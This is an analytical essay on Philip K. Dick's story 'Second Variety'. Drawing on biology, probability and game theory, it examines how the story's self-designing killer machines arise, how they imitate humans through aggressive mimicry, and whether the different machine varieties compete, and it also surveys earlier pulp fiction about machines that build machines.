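The features of each variety also work together. David's teddy bear makes the child look harmless and is also a weapon that can run along the ground by itself. A metal sphere would gain nothing from carrying one. The name, the dead parents and the request to come along help only a machine that can talk and pass for a child. Blind variation can build up a combination like this if each part is useful when it appears, but several of these parts would have been useless alone. The lead lining that Klaus describes, if it exists, also addresses an obstacle that someone had identified.

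The claws have also had little time to evolve, because they have been in use for less than a year. A factory that sent out a new batch every week would have had about fifty rounds, and people were still designing the claws for much of that time. Three rounds might be enough to spread a good design, as in the example, but fifty rounds of small accidental changes are very unlikely to produce a machine that can pass for an Austrian soldier.

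These arguments are good, but the appearance of foresight isn't quite proof of it. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. A thinker produces ideas without knowing beforehand which will work, tests them against some standard, and keeps the ones that pass. Campbell called the variation "blind" because the thinker lacks this knowledge, not because every idea is equally likely. The tests can also take place in the head, where a bad idea does no harm, so an onlooker sees only the successful result and takes it for foresight.

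A factory could work in the same way. It might generate thousands of possible machines, test them against a model of a bunker and a sentry, and build the best. People on the surface would see a sudden leap with no intermediate forms. The factory would be using blind variation and selection, but on plans rather than on actual claws. From the outside, this would still count as directed design, because the factory would have a goal and a way to measure progress toward it before it built anything. We can't tell from the story whether the factories design by this kind of trial and error.

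Another possibility lies between blind variation and full design. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, use the term guided variation for people learning a technique from others, improving it through their own experience and passing on the improved version. The changes tend toward what works because the person making them has tried it out. Unlike natural selection, guided variation can improve a technique even if every version is passed on equally often. A factory that corrected its one current model after each attack would be doing this. It would not need competing designs or a shift in output from one to another, but it would need reports from the field, and there is little evidence of those.

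### The lizard, the rats and Lysenko

On the second morning, as Hendricks, Klaus and Tasso set out for the UN lines, all three freeze when a lizard runs across a flat rock. It is exactly the colour of the ash. Klaus calls it "perfect adaptation" and says it proves "we" were right, then adds that he means Lysenko.

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics. He taught, wrongly, that a plant or animal's living conditions can directly change its heredity, and that it passes the useful changes on to its offspring. With Stalin's support, his teaching became official Soviet doctrine in 1948, and many geneticists lost their posts. It was still official when Dick finished "Second Variety" in 1952. An American reader of the time could easily have known Lysenko's name from the newspapers.

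The grey lizard on the rock doesn't prove Lysenko's theory, on which a few years of living in ash could turn lizards grey and make them breed grey young. Natural selection could do the same if some lizards were already grey and birds caught the others. The war has lasted six years, which allows six generations if lizards breed once a year. If we ignore the complications of sexual inheritance, a grey form that starts at 1% of the population and leaves 4.6 times as many young as the rest will reach 99% in that time. That is harsh selection, but it isn't absurd in a landscape with nowhere to hide. The lizard may also belong to a species that was always grey, or it may just be covered in dust, as David's legs and shoes are after an afternoon's walk.

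The remark seems to me mainly a joke. A soldier on the Soviet side sees one lizard and takes it as proof of the party's biology. It also resembles Tasso's joke the night before about perfect socialism, which had annoyed Klaus. In hindsight, the "we" may be a second joke. Coming from an Austrian conscript, it sounds like loyalty to the Soviet side, but Klaus is a machine, so it could also refer to the machines, though he quickly explains whom he means. Tasso's "we" is just as ambiguous when she talks about her bomb. Klaus's wording is weak evidence of his identity, and a first-time reader would probably miss it.

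The remark is even weaker evidence of how the factories work, because Klaus is talking about a lizard. Lysenko's idea would suit machines much better than animals. Taylor and Dorin point out that engineers could build in the inheritance of acquired characteristics, for example by copying everything a parent machine has learned into its offspring's brain. If the little claws that learned to hide in the ash sent that lesson back to the factory, and the next batch came out knowing it, Lysenko would have recognised this as a kind of inheritance, but no one in the story says this happened.

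The rats are a better example of evolution than anything else in the story. Just before the Russians appear on the ridge, Hendricks thinks of the big black rats that survived the claws. They are mutants that build shelters from saliva and ash, and he too sums them up with the word "adaptation". The claws hunt rats as a sideline. Mutations, presumably caused by the radiation, produce differences among the rats regardless of what a rat needs, and the survivors can pass those differences on when they breed. All of Lewontin's conditions plausibly hold. The shelters may help because claws find their prey by warmth and the walls might hide some of it, though Dick doesn't say so.

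The rats also weaken one of the arguments for directed design. Real rats would astonish us if they evolved a new way of building in six years, yet Hendricks finds it unremarkable. Dick was evidently willing to let evolution run at an impossible speed. So although blind selection would be a poor explanation for a David appearing so quickly in the real world, the speed doesn't show that Dick had ruled it out. The size of the jumps and the way the parts fit together are stronger evidence of design, because they don't depend on how fast evolution runs in the story.

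### A verdict on each model

Natural selection does not operate among individual claws. They differ, and some survive longer than others, but they have no descendants.

Natural selection among designs is possible but unproven. Designs vary, and factories copy them faithfully, but nothing in the story shows that a design's record in the field affects how many copies a factory makes. Even one scene in which a factory stopped making a type that failed would be evidence that it does. The growing number of types is slight evidence against selection.

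The factories probably don't produce new designs by blind variation, sending out randomly changed machines and keeping whichever designs work in battle. If they did, someone should have met many useless machines. The factories might still use trial and error internally, but that would be part of a design process with a goal.

Guided variation fits the early claws well, since technicians kept revising them. It fits the human-looking varieties less well, because a machine that looks like a wounded soldier isn't an improved version of the spherical claws.

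**Directed design** best describes what the factories do. They build whole new machines to serve an aim they already had. Rudi is closer to the truth here than Hendricks, although the factories' job now appears to include designing the next machine.

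## Why do the machines come to look like people?

By the opening scene, the claws are running short of easy victims. "Not much game for them any more," Lieutenant Scott remarks as they swarm over the runner. The soldiers left on either side live underground and raise the lid only for air or a look around. A metal sphere can slip in if it is nearby when the lid opens. Otherwise it has to cross open ground in front of an armed soldier who knows what it is.

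Rudi, who is human, supports Klaus's remark that soldiers shot the older claws on sight. "We were watching out for machines," he says of the northern wing. Whether a design gets in therefore depends on whether the defenders recognize it as a machine. A faster sphere has a slightly better chance, but a machine that the sentry mistakes for a man has a much better one, because the sentry holds his fire and opens the lid himself. This would be true whether the factories planned the disguise, as they probably did, or found it by trial and error.

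### The firefly's false answer

Biologists call this kind of deception aggressive mimicry. *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins* (Fujisawa, Sakai and Kuwamura, 2020) defines it as a predator or parasite (the mimic) gaining access to its prey by closely copying another organism (the model) that a third (the dupe) finds attractive or harmless. In the story, David is the mimic, real orphans are the model, and whoever lets him in is the dupe.

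Some American fireflies hunt this way. A male of the genus *Photinus* flashes as he flies at night, and a female of his species answers from a perch after a characteristic delay. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, give the same answer and eat the male if they can catch him. Lloyd (1965), in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris*, reported the first field observations. While he was imitating males with a pocket flashlight to find their females, *Photuris* females answered him five times. One in Virginia waited 5.5 seconds, exactly as a female of the local *Photinus* species would. In Florida he watched another answer twelve passing males in half an hour. All of them came at least part of the way, and she caught the last.

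Her low success rate seems to be normal. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports 92 observations of hunting females in a Mexican forest, only nine of which ended in a catch. The males often hovered within a metre and exchanged signals for several minutes without coming closer, which they don't do with females of their own species. The hunters partly hid their lanterns, perhaps to avoid revealing how much larger they were.

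Maquitico and colleagues also point out that a mimic only has to copy the parts of a signal that the receiver uses to judge it. This explains how David can be such a poor imitation of a boy and still work. He turns down food, doesn't seem to know what a claw is, and rarely says more than a few words, but a sentry looking through a view sight sees only a small figure in short trousers holding a toy. People can also miss the additional clues at touching distance. When Tasso lays her cold hand on Hendricks's forehead, he thinks nothing of it.

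The comparison with fireflies fails in several places. A female firefly gets food from her catch, along with chemicals that protect her and her eggs, so good deceivers can leave more young, but a David gets nothing from a bunker and doesn't reproduce. The firefly also catches one male at a time and takes hours to eat him, whereas one David inside a bunker lets in hundreds more. She can live on a success rate of 10%, but the same rate would destroy an army. A male firefly has to take some risk, because he would never mate if he ignored every answering flash. A sentry can keep the lid shut against everybody, although other people may die as a result.

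### What each disguise exploits

The Wounded Soldier exploits pity. He knocks and begs, and his missing leg excuses his clumsy movements. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* reports that an English poet wrote in 1575 that the shrike cries as if in distress and other birds flock to the sound. The poet describes the same trick, though his account is an old report rather than a modern observation.

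David exploits soldiers' wish to look after children. "Soldiers are suckers for children," Klaus says. When Hendricks meets David, he has a long walk ahead and good reasons to refuse to take him along, but he gives in at the thought that the boy might really be alone. Most of what is wrong with David could be effects of the war.

Rather than pity, Klaus exploits comradeship, which in an army comes from sharing food, duties and complaints. He says he is an Austrian whom the Soviets conscripted "God knows when". His account has almost no details to check, but plenty of tired conscripts might talk like that.

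Tasso exploits the men's wish for company. She never has to get past a sentry, because the men leave the bunker and come to her, apparently taking turns. Rudi spent his hour off duty with two machines, Tasso and Klaus, though he believes that he and Klaus were "saved by our lusts". With Hendricks she relies on other needs, dragging him out of the fighting, making coffee and sitting by the fire until he wakes.

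A man who felt none of these things would be hard to fool, but he would also be a poor comrade.

### Photographs and identical copies

Each machine looks convincingly human alone, but seeing identical copies together exposes them. One photograph in Klaus's packet shows a wounded soldier beside a path. The next shows two of them side by side, exactly alike, and even twins would be unlikely to have lost the same leg. The pictures of David show one boy, then two, then three.

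Once the photographs circulate, a sentry only has to check whether the figure outside matches the picture, which is much easier than deciding whether it is human.

Reef fish face a similar problem. The bluestreak cleaner wrasse eats parasites off larger fish, which hold still for it, and some blennies look like the wrasse but bite instead. *Who Resembles Whom?* reports that a fish may pose for the same false cleaner several times in quick succession, and be bitten each time, before learning to avoid it. Cheney and Côté (2005), in *Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis*, found that another such blenny's attacks succeeded more often where mimics were rare relative to real cleaners. The attacks also succeeded more often where there were more potential victims, perhaps because each victim then had fewer chances to learn.

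By that reasoning, sending hundreds of Davids to one stretch of front should ruin the disguise there. But the soldiers can't learn as the fish do, because a single mistake destroys the bunker, and somebody has to survive to tell the others. Klaus and Rudi had only seen pictures of the Wounded Soldier when they came upon the Davids, but they knew from those pictures that a machine could look human, and they understood at once. The UN side had no pictures, so the old disguises still worked there.

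The factories could have made the photographs nearly useless by giving every David a different face. *When perfection isn't enough* shows how much individual differences can matter in birds' eggs. As a population, African cuckoos lay eggs that match those of their hosts, the drongos, almost perfectly. But drongo eggs vary, so a random cuckoo egg seldom matches the clutch it lands in. A simulation based on real eggs predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs in their nests. If all drongo eggs looked alike, the predicted rate fell to 35.9%.

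A sentry who knows his comrades individually has some protection against a machine that merely looks like a soldier, but not against one that looks like an unfamiliar orphan, because he doesn't know what that orphan should look like.

### The missing number

Klaus guesses that the missing second type was a failure, and nobody in the cellar objects. He may be trying to mislead the others, but the guess is natural. It depends on a mistake about where the plates come from.

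A plate reaches the wall only after somebody has recognised a machine and shot it, so the wall records the disguises that failed at least once. A type that nobody sees through leaves no plate, and neither does one that never left the factory. Statisticians would call this selection bias, because whether a type gets into the sample depends on what the soldiers want to know.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the soldiers start with three equally likely explanations and then ask how likely they would be, under each, to have no plate by now.

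| Explanation | Chance of having no plate | Probability after noticing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The factory abandoned the type | 100% | 50% |
| The type is in the field and easy to recognise | 10% | 5% |
| The type is in the field and hard to recognise | 90% | 45% |

The gap between the known First and Third Varieties is good evidence that the Second, if it still exists, is not easy to recognise. It hardly helps the soldiers tell whether the type no longer exists or works very well. Since a type that works very well could kill them, they should have worried about that possibility more than they did.

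The people in the cellar make a related mistake when they talk as if there were only three types, much as the Soviet command had assumed that the one type it knew of was the only one. After shooting Rudi, Klaus announces that they have identified all three types and that "the danger is less." But the highest number anyone has found gives only the minimum number of types. Hendricks understands this when he reads the plate inside Klaus and thinks "at least four", after Tasso has already left in the rocket.

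Hendricks mistakenly believes that only one type of machine remains unidentified, which helps Tasso. So when gears fly out of Klaus, Hendricks concludes that he has found the Second Variety and stops looking for it.

### The sentry's choice

Suppose a stranger knocks and the sentry can't tell what he is. Let *p* be the share of machines among the strangers who knock, *B* the gain from admitting a human being and *C* the loss from admitting a machine. Keeping the lid shut counts as zero. On average, admitting the stranger is worth (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *C*, which is above zero only if

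*p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*)

With *B* = 1 and *C* = 99, the limit is 1%. These numbers don't come from Dick. If a machine kills everyone in the bunker and all lives count equally, *C* is the number of people inside. A sentry guarding 99 people should therefore refuse every stranger if two in a hundred are machines. For a platoon of thirty, the limit is about 3%.

A test would help. Suppose it catches 90% of machines but wrongly rejects 10% of people, and 5% of strangers are machines. Out of 1,000 strangers, 50 are machines and 950 are human. The test lets through 5 machines and 855 people, so about 0.6% of those who pass are machines. That is below the limit, so the sentry can admit anyone who passes.

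| Machines among 1,000 strangers | Machines that pass | People who pass | Machines' share of those who pass | Best choice at a 1% limit | People left outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 891 | 0.1% | Admit those who pass | 99 |
| 50 | 5 | 855 | 0.6% | Admit those who pass | 95 |
| 100 | 10 | 810 | 1.2% | Admit no one | 900 |

Once machines make up more than about 8% of strangers, the test is no longer good enough, and the sentry should keep the lid shut even to those who pass it.

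The test also works only if the machines stay the same. An offer of food would expose David but not Tasso, who drinks coffee. If 50 of 1,000 strangers are machines of a new type that always passes, and the test still rejects a tenth of the people, then 50 machines and 855 people pass. Machines make up 5.5% of that group, so a stranger who passes is slightly more likely to be a machine than he was before the test.

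In December 1944, German commandos in American uniforms were behind American lines. Sentries tested unfamiliar soldiers by asking about baseball scores and Mickey Mouse's friends, according to Mullins in *The Story of Hitler's Trojan Horse at the Battle of the Bulge*. Nobody in Dick's cellar tests anyone's knowledge or asks anyone to prick a finger. Only shooting someone settles the matter, and it shows that Klaus is a machine and that Rudi was human.

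### The cost to real refugees

In the example with 50 machines, the test rejects 140 strangers, and 95 of them are human. So although the test is right nine times out of ten, about two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes. Without the test, though, the sentry's rule would shut out all 950 humans. In the story, people who are shut out have to stay in the open among claws that hunt anything warm.

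The machines' disguises therefore harm real orphans and real wounded soldiers. Mimics harm the cleaner wrasse in the same way. In the study *Cleaner wrasse mimics inflict higher costs on their models*, young wrasse cleaned less when mimics were nearby, and less still when the mimics attacked more. Apparently the other fish were avoiding places where they were likely to be bitten, and so avoided the real cleaners too.

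A few impostors can be enough to disrupt an army. Only ten or so of the volunteers for the German operation in 1944 spoke fluent English, and a few dozen more could manage a simple conversation, according to the National WWII Museum's *Operation Greif*. But rumour greatly inflated their numbers, and reports of assassination squads kept Generals Eisenhower and Bradley in their headquarters, which hampered the American response to the offensive.

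During the Korean War, American commanders feared that disguised North Korean soldiers were moving among refugees. The American ambassador, John Muccio, described in a letter the decisions made at a meeting on 25 July 1950. *The Massacre at No Gun Ri* recounts that troops would fire warning shots at refugees who approached from north of the American lines, and would shoot those who kept coming. An Army spokesman later argued that the letter described a proposed policy, not an approved one. Late that month, American troops killed a large number of refugees at No Gun Ri, many of them women and children. Former soldiers gave the Associated Press figures ranging from 100 to "hundreds", while the Koreans who sought compensation said 300 were shot and another 100 died in an air attack. Dick wrote "Second Variety" while the war was still going on, though nothing connects the story to No Gun Ri in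 particular.

### Rudi, Scott and Leone

The same fear gives Klaus, himself a machine, an excuse to murder Rudi inside the shelter. Klaus's claim that he heard a whirr is a feeble reason for the shooting, but everyone there knows that a man might be a machine, so Hendricks can believe that a frightened soldier shot a comrade by mistake.

The story never reveals Klaus's real motive. If Tasso is right that Rudi had learned something about Klaus, the accusation removes a witness and, until the others look at the body, seems to account for the missing type. Hendricks, unaware that Klaus is a machine, saves him out of decency. He won't let Tasso shoot Klaus because they would be doing what Klaus did to Rudi.

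The sentry's rule wouldn't have helped Hendricks much here. Two of his three companions are machines, a proportion far above any sensible limit, but the rule works only if he can safely refuse a stranger. He is miles from his bunker and needs other people to help protect him. He also has little evidence of who is human. Shooting at other machines doesn't prove it, since Klaus, who is a machine, had helped to shoot the David that was following Hendricks.

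The machines that answer Hendricks by radio need even less of a disguise than the ones in the cellar. Before anyone answers, Hendricks admits that he wouldn't reply to a man calling from the Soviet lines either, so his men's silence could mean that they are dead or being careful. When "Scott" does answer that night, he says little beyond "yes", "no" and "Everything is all right." The next day, "Leone" sounds just like "Scott".

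Hendricks himself supplies the names Scott and Leone. The voice tells him nothing that only those men could know, and the poor signal would explain the way it sounds. He could have asked about the general he spoke to before he left, or what Leone found in the runner's hand. Instead, at Klaus's suggestion, he orders them to come up to the surface, which turns out to be a fairly good test. Real subordinates would probably obey, or at least give a reason for refusing. The voice does neither, but Hendricks starts down the steps anyway.

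## Why do the machines turn on each other?

When Davids pour out of the UN bunker on the second evening, Tasso throws a bomb among them. Soon afterwards she shoots Klaus. Thinking about the bomb the next morning, Hendricks concludes that the varieties are arming against each other. Yet the machines closing in on him at that moment are of three different types and ignore one another.

### Who attacks whom

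| Machines | At peace | In conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Davids and Wounded Soldiers | Occupy the UN bunker together; advance together on the last morning | No scene |
| Tassos and the Davids and Wounded Soldiers | Advance together on the last morning | Tasso shoots and bombs them at the bunker |
| Klaus and the Davids | No scene | Klaus and Rudi shoot two near the Soviet bunker and fire on the one following Hendricks; Klaus fires on more at the UN bunker |
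| Klaus and Tasso | Share a cellar and a day's walk | Tasso abandons him, then shoots him |
| Older claws and Davids | Gather at the same bunker | No scene |
| Older claws and the pair passing as Klaus and Tasso | A few follow Tasso and Hendricks, then turn back | Claws race up the rise toward both and surround Klaus; Tasso shoots one near the well |

In every clash between the machines, at least one of them is posing as a human in front of a real human. The Davids and Wounded Soldiers who come up the bunker steps have stopped pretending, as have the Tassos who walk toward Hendricks without expression on the last morning, and these machines do not fight each other.

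The varieties may therefore not be in conflict at all, and Tasso may destroy a few machines to win Hendricks's trust. She tells him that neither of them would still exist without the bomb, and later reminds him that he would be dead if she hadn't dragged him away. In return she gets a rocket, a map and a signal code, and the machines lose only some Davids, which the factories turn out by the hundred.

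Klaus is a more valuable machine to sacrifice, but he may already have revealed that he is a machine. Before approaching the bunker, Hendricks had warned that nobody without a tab would have a chance among the claws there. Klaus has no tab, yet he walks out. Hendricks is asking how he managed it when Tasso fires. Even if Tasso was on Klaus's side, she might have shot him before he had to answer.

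The attack on Hendricks fits this reading less well. The Davids at the bunker try to kill the one man in the area who might know a way to the moon, and they nearly succeed. They must either not know what Tasso wants from him or not care.

### How much the bomb proves

Tasso says the concussion from her bomb disabled most of the machines because they are delicate. Every Tasso in the last scene wears the same bomb, so it is standard equipment for her type. She doesn't seem to need it for her usual work, since the men come to her cellar willingly. It is reasonable to guess that the bomb is meant for use against other machines.

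Hendricks goes further and decides that the designer knew about the other varieties and made the bomb only to destroy them. Neither conclusion follows from what he has seen. A concussion would damage delicate machinery of any kind, so the designer need not have known about any particular variety. Klaus was up on the rise when the bomb went off and was still fighting afterwards, so nobody has seen it work on a Klaus. The bomb also harms people. It badly injured Hendricks even though he was behind a concrete wall, and such a bomb could presumably kill a platoon inside a closed bunker.

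Hendricks is in poor condition here too, since he is concussed and has just swallowed several narcotic capsules. He thinks that he "had been right about the bomb, after all", but the story contains no earlier theory of his, only a question about where Tasso got it. Dick doesn't prepare the reader for the bomb either. When Hendricks studies Tasso on her cot, the narrator lists a counter, cartridges and a medicine kit, but no bomb.

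Still, Dick ends the story with Hendricks's conclusion, and nothing in the story contradicts it, so he presumably meant readers to accept it. The bomb is the best evidence of real hostility between the varieties.

### Four explanations

Tasso's account of separate factories suggests that the machines may have no way to recognise each other. UN soldiers wear tabs so that the claws will spare them, but nobody mentions anything similar for machines. Klaus and Tasso could then have shared a cellar without either knowing that the other was a robot. Some of what they say would be more honest than it looks. Tasso tells Hendricks that she suspected him for a while because he protected Klaus, and she may really have wondered whether he was a machine. Even Klaus's excuse for killing Rudi, that he took him for a claw, could be true.

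The last scene is a problem for this explanation, because three types advance together without hesitating. But they may not be cooperating. They may all be heading for the only human in sight. A machine that isn't acting like a person is not a target, so the others leave it alone. This reading works on open ground but is less convincing in the bunker, where Davids and Wounded Soldiers are confined together and come out fighting on the same side.

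**Disguises that deceive other machines** would explain why the older claws surround Klaus. The claws hunt by warmth, so if a factory gave Klaus body heat as well as sweat, they would treat him as a man. If the Davids are cold, the claws would ignore them, which would also explain how David gets away from them, as Hendricks asks when they meet. On this view, a machine that imitates a human well is in danger from its own side, and Tasso's bomb might be protection against the older claws rather than a weapon against rival varieties.

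The evidence for warmth is mixed. Claws race toward Tasso as well as Klaus, but her hand is cold when she touches Hendricks's forehead that night. The claws also circle Klaus, whereas a single sphere killed the Russian runner within moments. Perhaps their blades couldn't get through Klaus's metal hull. Tasso does not seem to have been deceived by him for long, if at all. When Hendricks says that Klaus was the Second Variety, she replies that she had always thought so. She knew this was false because she is the Second Variety herself, but she could have known that he was a machine.

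Rivalry over the Moon Base fits the order of events. In the cellar Hendricks lets slip that the governments and industries are on the moon, and one of the others asks him for details. Klaus kills Rudi later that evening, which leaves two machines, Klaus and Tasso, with Hendricks, who knows about the base. The next day Tasso rescues Hendricks, shoots Klaus and asks for a way to the moon. She doesn't yet know that the rocket exists when she shoots Klaus, so she can't have done it to get the only seat, but she could have wanted Hendricks to herself.

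But a factory designed the bomb before Tasso met Hendricks, so this rivalry can't be the reason for it. The explanation also doesn't account for why the varieties had separate interests in the first place. If they all wanted the same thing, it would not matter which of them reached the moon, and they would have no reason to compete for the route.

The last possibility is that the factories inherited **the purpose of fighting a war, which requires an enemy**. They began as munitions plants, and the people they were meant to defeat are running out. If they keep designing weapons, other factories' machines are the obvious targets. This fits the ending, but nobody in the story describes the machines' purpose this way. Tasso says the Americans designed them to hunt and destroy human life. A machine with that job has no reason to attack another machine, and it should stop when the people are gone.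 The bomb also appears while there are still people left to kill.

A combination of these ideas explains the scenes better than any one alone. Machines from different factories may usually ignore each other but fight when one mistakes another for a human or gets in the way of another's goal. That would explain both the shared bunker and the shooting of Klaus, but such fights would not amount to a war between varieties.

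### A game for two factories

Suppose, though, that two factories do have separate interests. Each can either design weapons against the other's machines or put all its effort into hunting people. The numbers below, which don't come from Dick, rank the outcomes for each factory from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Factory A's number first in each pair.

| | Factory B refrains | Factory B arms |
|---|---|---|
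| Factory A refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Factory A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 3 by refraining and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by refraining and 2 by arming. So A does better by arming whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. They both arm and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by refraining.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. RAND was interested in game theory because it might apply to nuclear strategy. Dick finished his story two years later, but there is no sign that he knew of their work.

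The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for the argument to work. A factory could therefore decide to arm without knowing anything about the other factory's intentions. Better communication would not prevent an arms race, because a promise to refrain doesn't change the payoffs.

Tasso's account of the factories, the bomb and the shooting of Klaus give some support to the assumption that the factories have separate interests, though the consecutive numbers on the type plates suggest at least some coordination. The whole result depends on the assumption of separate interests. If each factory aimed instead for the two factories' combined success, and we treat the ranks as quantities so that we can add them, the total would be 6 if both refrain, 5 if one arms and 4 if both do. Each factory would then do better by refraining, whatever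 the other did.

The game also assumes that the factories can't make an enforceable agreement, and Dick never says whether they can. Suppose some authority could impose a penalty of 2 on any factory that armed. Arming would then bring 2 instead of 4 against a factory that refrained, and 0 instead of 2 against one that armed, so refraining would be better in both cases. The characters never mention such an authority, but they don't know how the factories are organised, and whatever assigns the type numbers might also be able to impose penalties.

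Finally, the table describes a single choice, but the factories have been producing new types for weeks. In a repeated game, a factory that noticed the other's weapons could arm in response, and that threat might be enough to keep both from starting.

### The soldiers' excuse

After the runner's death, Leone says of the claws, "If we hadn't invented them, they would have." A few minutes later Hendricks says he wishes nobody had invented them, and someone gives him the same answer almost word for word.

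The soldiers give only half of the argument for arming, that the UN had better have claws if the Soviet side is going to build them. The other half is that the UN would gain by building claws even if the Soviets never did, which is closer to what happened. When the first claws appeared, the Soviet Union had practically won the war and had little need for a new weapon, while the UN was desperate. The Soviets have since had almost a year to copy the claws, but the story never shows a Soviet one.

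Leone's belief could matter even if it is false. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, says the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union is usually modeled as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He accepts that the two countries' preferences resembled one for much of the Cold War, but argues that a "Perceptual Dilemma" had since become the better model. In a Perceptual Dilemma, each side most wants both to disarm, but thinks the other most wants to arm alone.

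We can see the difference by swapping the two best outcomes, so that refraining together is worth 4 and arming alone is worth 3. Each side now does better to refrain if the other refrains, but still does better to arm if the other arms. Let *q* be the chance that the other side arms, and treat the ranks as quantities again. Refraining is worth 4 − 3*q* on average and arming is worth 3 − *q*, so arming is better when *q* is more than one half. A government that would prefer a world without claws will therefore build them anyway if it thinks the other side probably will.

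The soldiers' excuse expresses that belief. Factories that communicate little could make the same mistake about each other, though the reader can't rule out that they would be right.

### Is it an arms race yet?

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) defines an evolutionary arms race as a runaway escalation that may arise when two lineages keep adapting to each other. An adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, can change the selection pressure on the other, such as its prey, and lead to a counter-adaptation.

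The contest between people and claws looks like an evolutionary arms race, although the people and the factories respond by design or decision, not through natural selection. Each time the soldiers learned to deal with one kind of claw, another appeared that they were not ready for.

Tasso's bomb is the only move one variety makes against another, and no other type seems to have a counter to it. When it lands at the bunker entrance, one of the Wounded Soldiers goes toward it and bends down to pick it up. In the two-factory game, this would be the outcome in which only one side arms. When Hendricks thinks that the machines are designing weapons "against each other," he assumes a second weapon that he has never seen.

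Biologists also have trouble showing that each side in an arms race is evolving in response to the other. *Approximate Bayesian estimation of coevolutionary arms races* describes the evidence as convincing in some well-studied cases, but says we know much less about how common and how reciprocal such races are in general.

Dawkins and Krebs also doubt that arms races between competing species matter much when both sides are doing the same thing, because competitors tend to diverge instead of escalating. The varieties are different, and factories that exploit different human weaknesses have less to fight over, at least while there are enough people for all of them. Dawkins and Krebs find such races more plausible within a species, as when males compete with other males. Competition within a species might be the better comparison if the numbered varieties are all one kind of machine.

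If the other factories did respond to the bomb, they might all build better and better bombs without gaining a lasting advantage. Scott and Queller (2019) model similar "Sisyphean" arms races in *Long‐term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model*, where each side keeps improving while its opponent keeps undoing its progress.

The soldiers, who are the prey, lose to the machines, though biology might have led us to expect the reverse. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* discusses the "life–dinner principle" of Dawkins and Krebs, which holds that a predator that fails loses a meal, but prey that fails loses its life. Other things being equal, selection should therefore be stronger on the prey, and defences should be more effective than attacks. But the principle depends on selection over many generations, and the factories can bring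 out a new type within weeks.

### The last line

Facing death, Hendricks thinks that the machines "were already beginning to design weapons to use against each other". The thought makes him feel "a little better", although he has just realised that he gave Tasso the means to reach the Moon Base. The idea that his killers will have enemies of their own may feel like revenge, or he may hope that the machines will destroy each other before they kill everyone, though he has no evidence that they will.

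The narrator also calls it an "ironic thought". The UN built the claws to win a war between two human powers, and now the claws' own factories seem to be preparing for war with each other. Leone's excuse would apply to them too. The irony is also personal, because the weapon that makes Hendricks feel better is the one Tasso used to gain his trust. This reading has the most support because the story uses the word "ironic", and it is compatible with the small consolation.

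The line could also mean that the machines now have a society, and that it has wars like ours. In his argument with Rudi on the first night, Hendricks spoke of "the beginning of the new society". If the varieties are now fighting for themselves, they are doing more than the job they were given, and Hendricks was right. But a bomb alone doesn't show that the machines have a society. The Tassos carry the same weapon and move as a group, which is some evidence for one, but the final scene also shows them walking peacefully behind the Davids. Dick wrote more about the claws' later history in the sequel, but "Second Variety" leaves a machine society as a possibility.

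None of these readings is of practical help to Hendricks. A future war between factories can't stop the machines in front of him, which aren't fighting each other. The Tassos reach for him with their bombs still on their belts. Hostility between two varieties also doesn't make either of them friendly to people. In the two-factory game, the outcome 2, 2 is bad for the factories, but neither factory's score includes human survival.

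Hendricks benefited once from a fight between machines, when Tasso's bomb stopped the Davids at the bunker. But she kept him alive because she needed a way to the moon, and the same explosion left him too badly hurt to stop her from taking the rocket.

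## How does it compare with other stories of machines that make machines?

For more than 25 years before "Second Variety" appeared, American pulp magazines had been printing stories about machines that design other machines. Dick returned to related ideas several times. Unlike most of the earlier writers, who were thinking about progress, he was thinking about a war.

### Machines that design machines before Dick

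The earliest pulp story of this kind described in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) is Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926). A sacked professor called Detmold makes a conscious metal brain and gives it arms. While he is in hospital, the brain disappears from his laboratory and builds metal giants, which soon attack nearby towns. It gives them some intelligence but takes care not to repeat Detmold's mistake of making his creation powerful enough to revolt. The factories in "Second Variety" take no apparent precaution of this kind. Tasso carries a bomb that works on other machines and apparently decides for herself when to throw it.

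Hamilton only hints that the brain could make another brain. The British writer S. Fowler Wright made self-reproduction and self-design his main subject in "Automata", which *Weird Tales* printed in 1929. In Taylor and Dorin's summary, machines stop needing people to service them, then reproduce, then learn to design their own offspring, and humanity dies out. Wright treats this as the next stage of evolution and suggests that only "a war sufficiently disastrous to destroy the world's machinery" could have prevented it.

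Dick's war is disastrous enough to drive American industry off the Earth, but it has the opposite of the effect Wright expected. The buried munitions plants survive, and the losing side is desperate enough to put them to a new use. Wright could reply that the war he had in mind would have reached the plants too.

John W. Campbell, who later became an influential science fiction editor, took a kinder view of such machines in "The Last Evolution" (1932). In his story, people and machines live together, and human creativity complements machine logic. When invaders arrive from another solar system, the machines design a super-intelligent machine, which leads to a series of better ones, and the last drives the invaders off. By then there are no people left, but the last two had consoled themselves that the machines would go on in their place. Hendricks also talks of a race to come after man, but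 the idea gives him no comfort.

In Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), published under the name Don A. Stuart, a human-like people on the planet Dwranl, nearly an anagram of Darwin, build a thinking machine and set it to making better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after them so well that they lose the ability to look after themselves and begin to worship it. The machine concludes that it is harming them and leaves.

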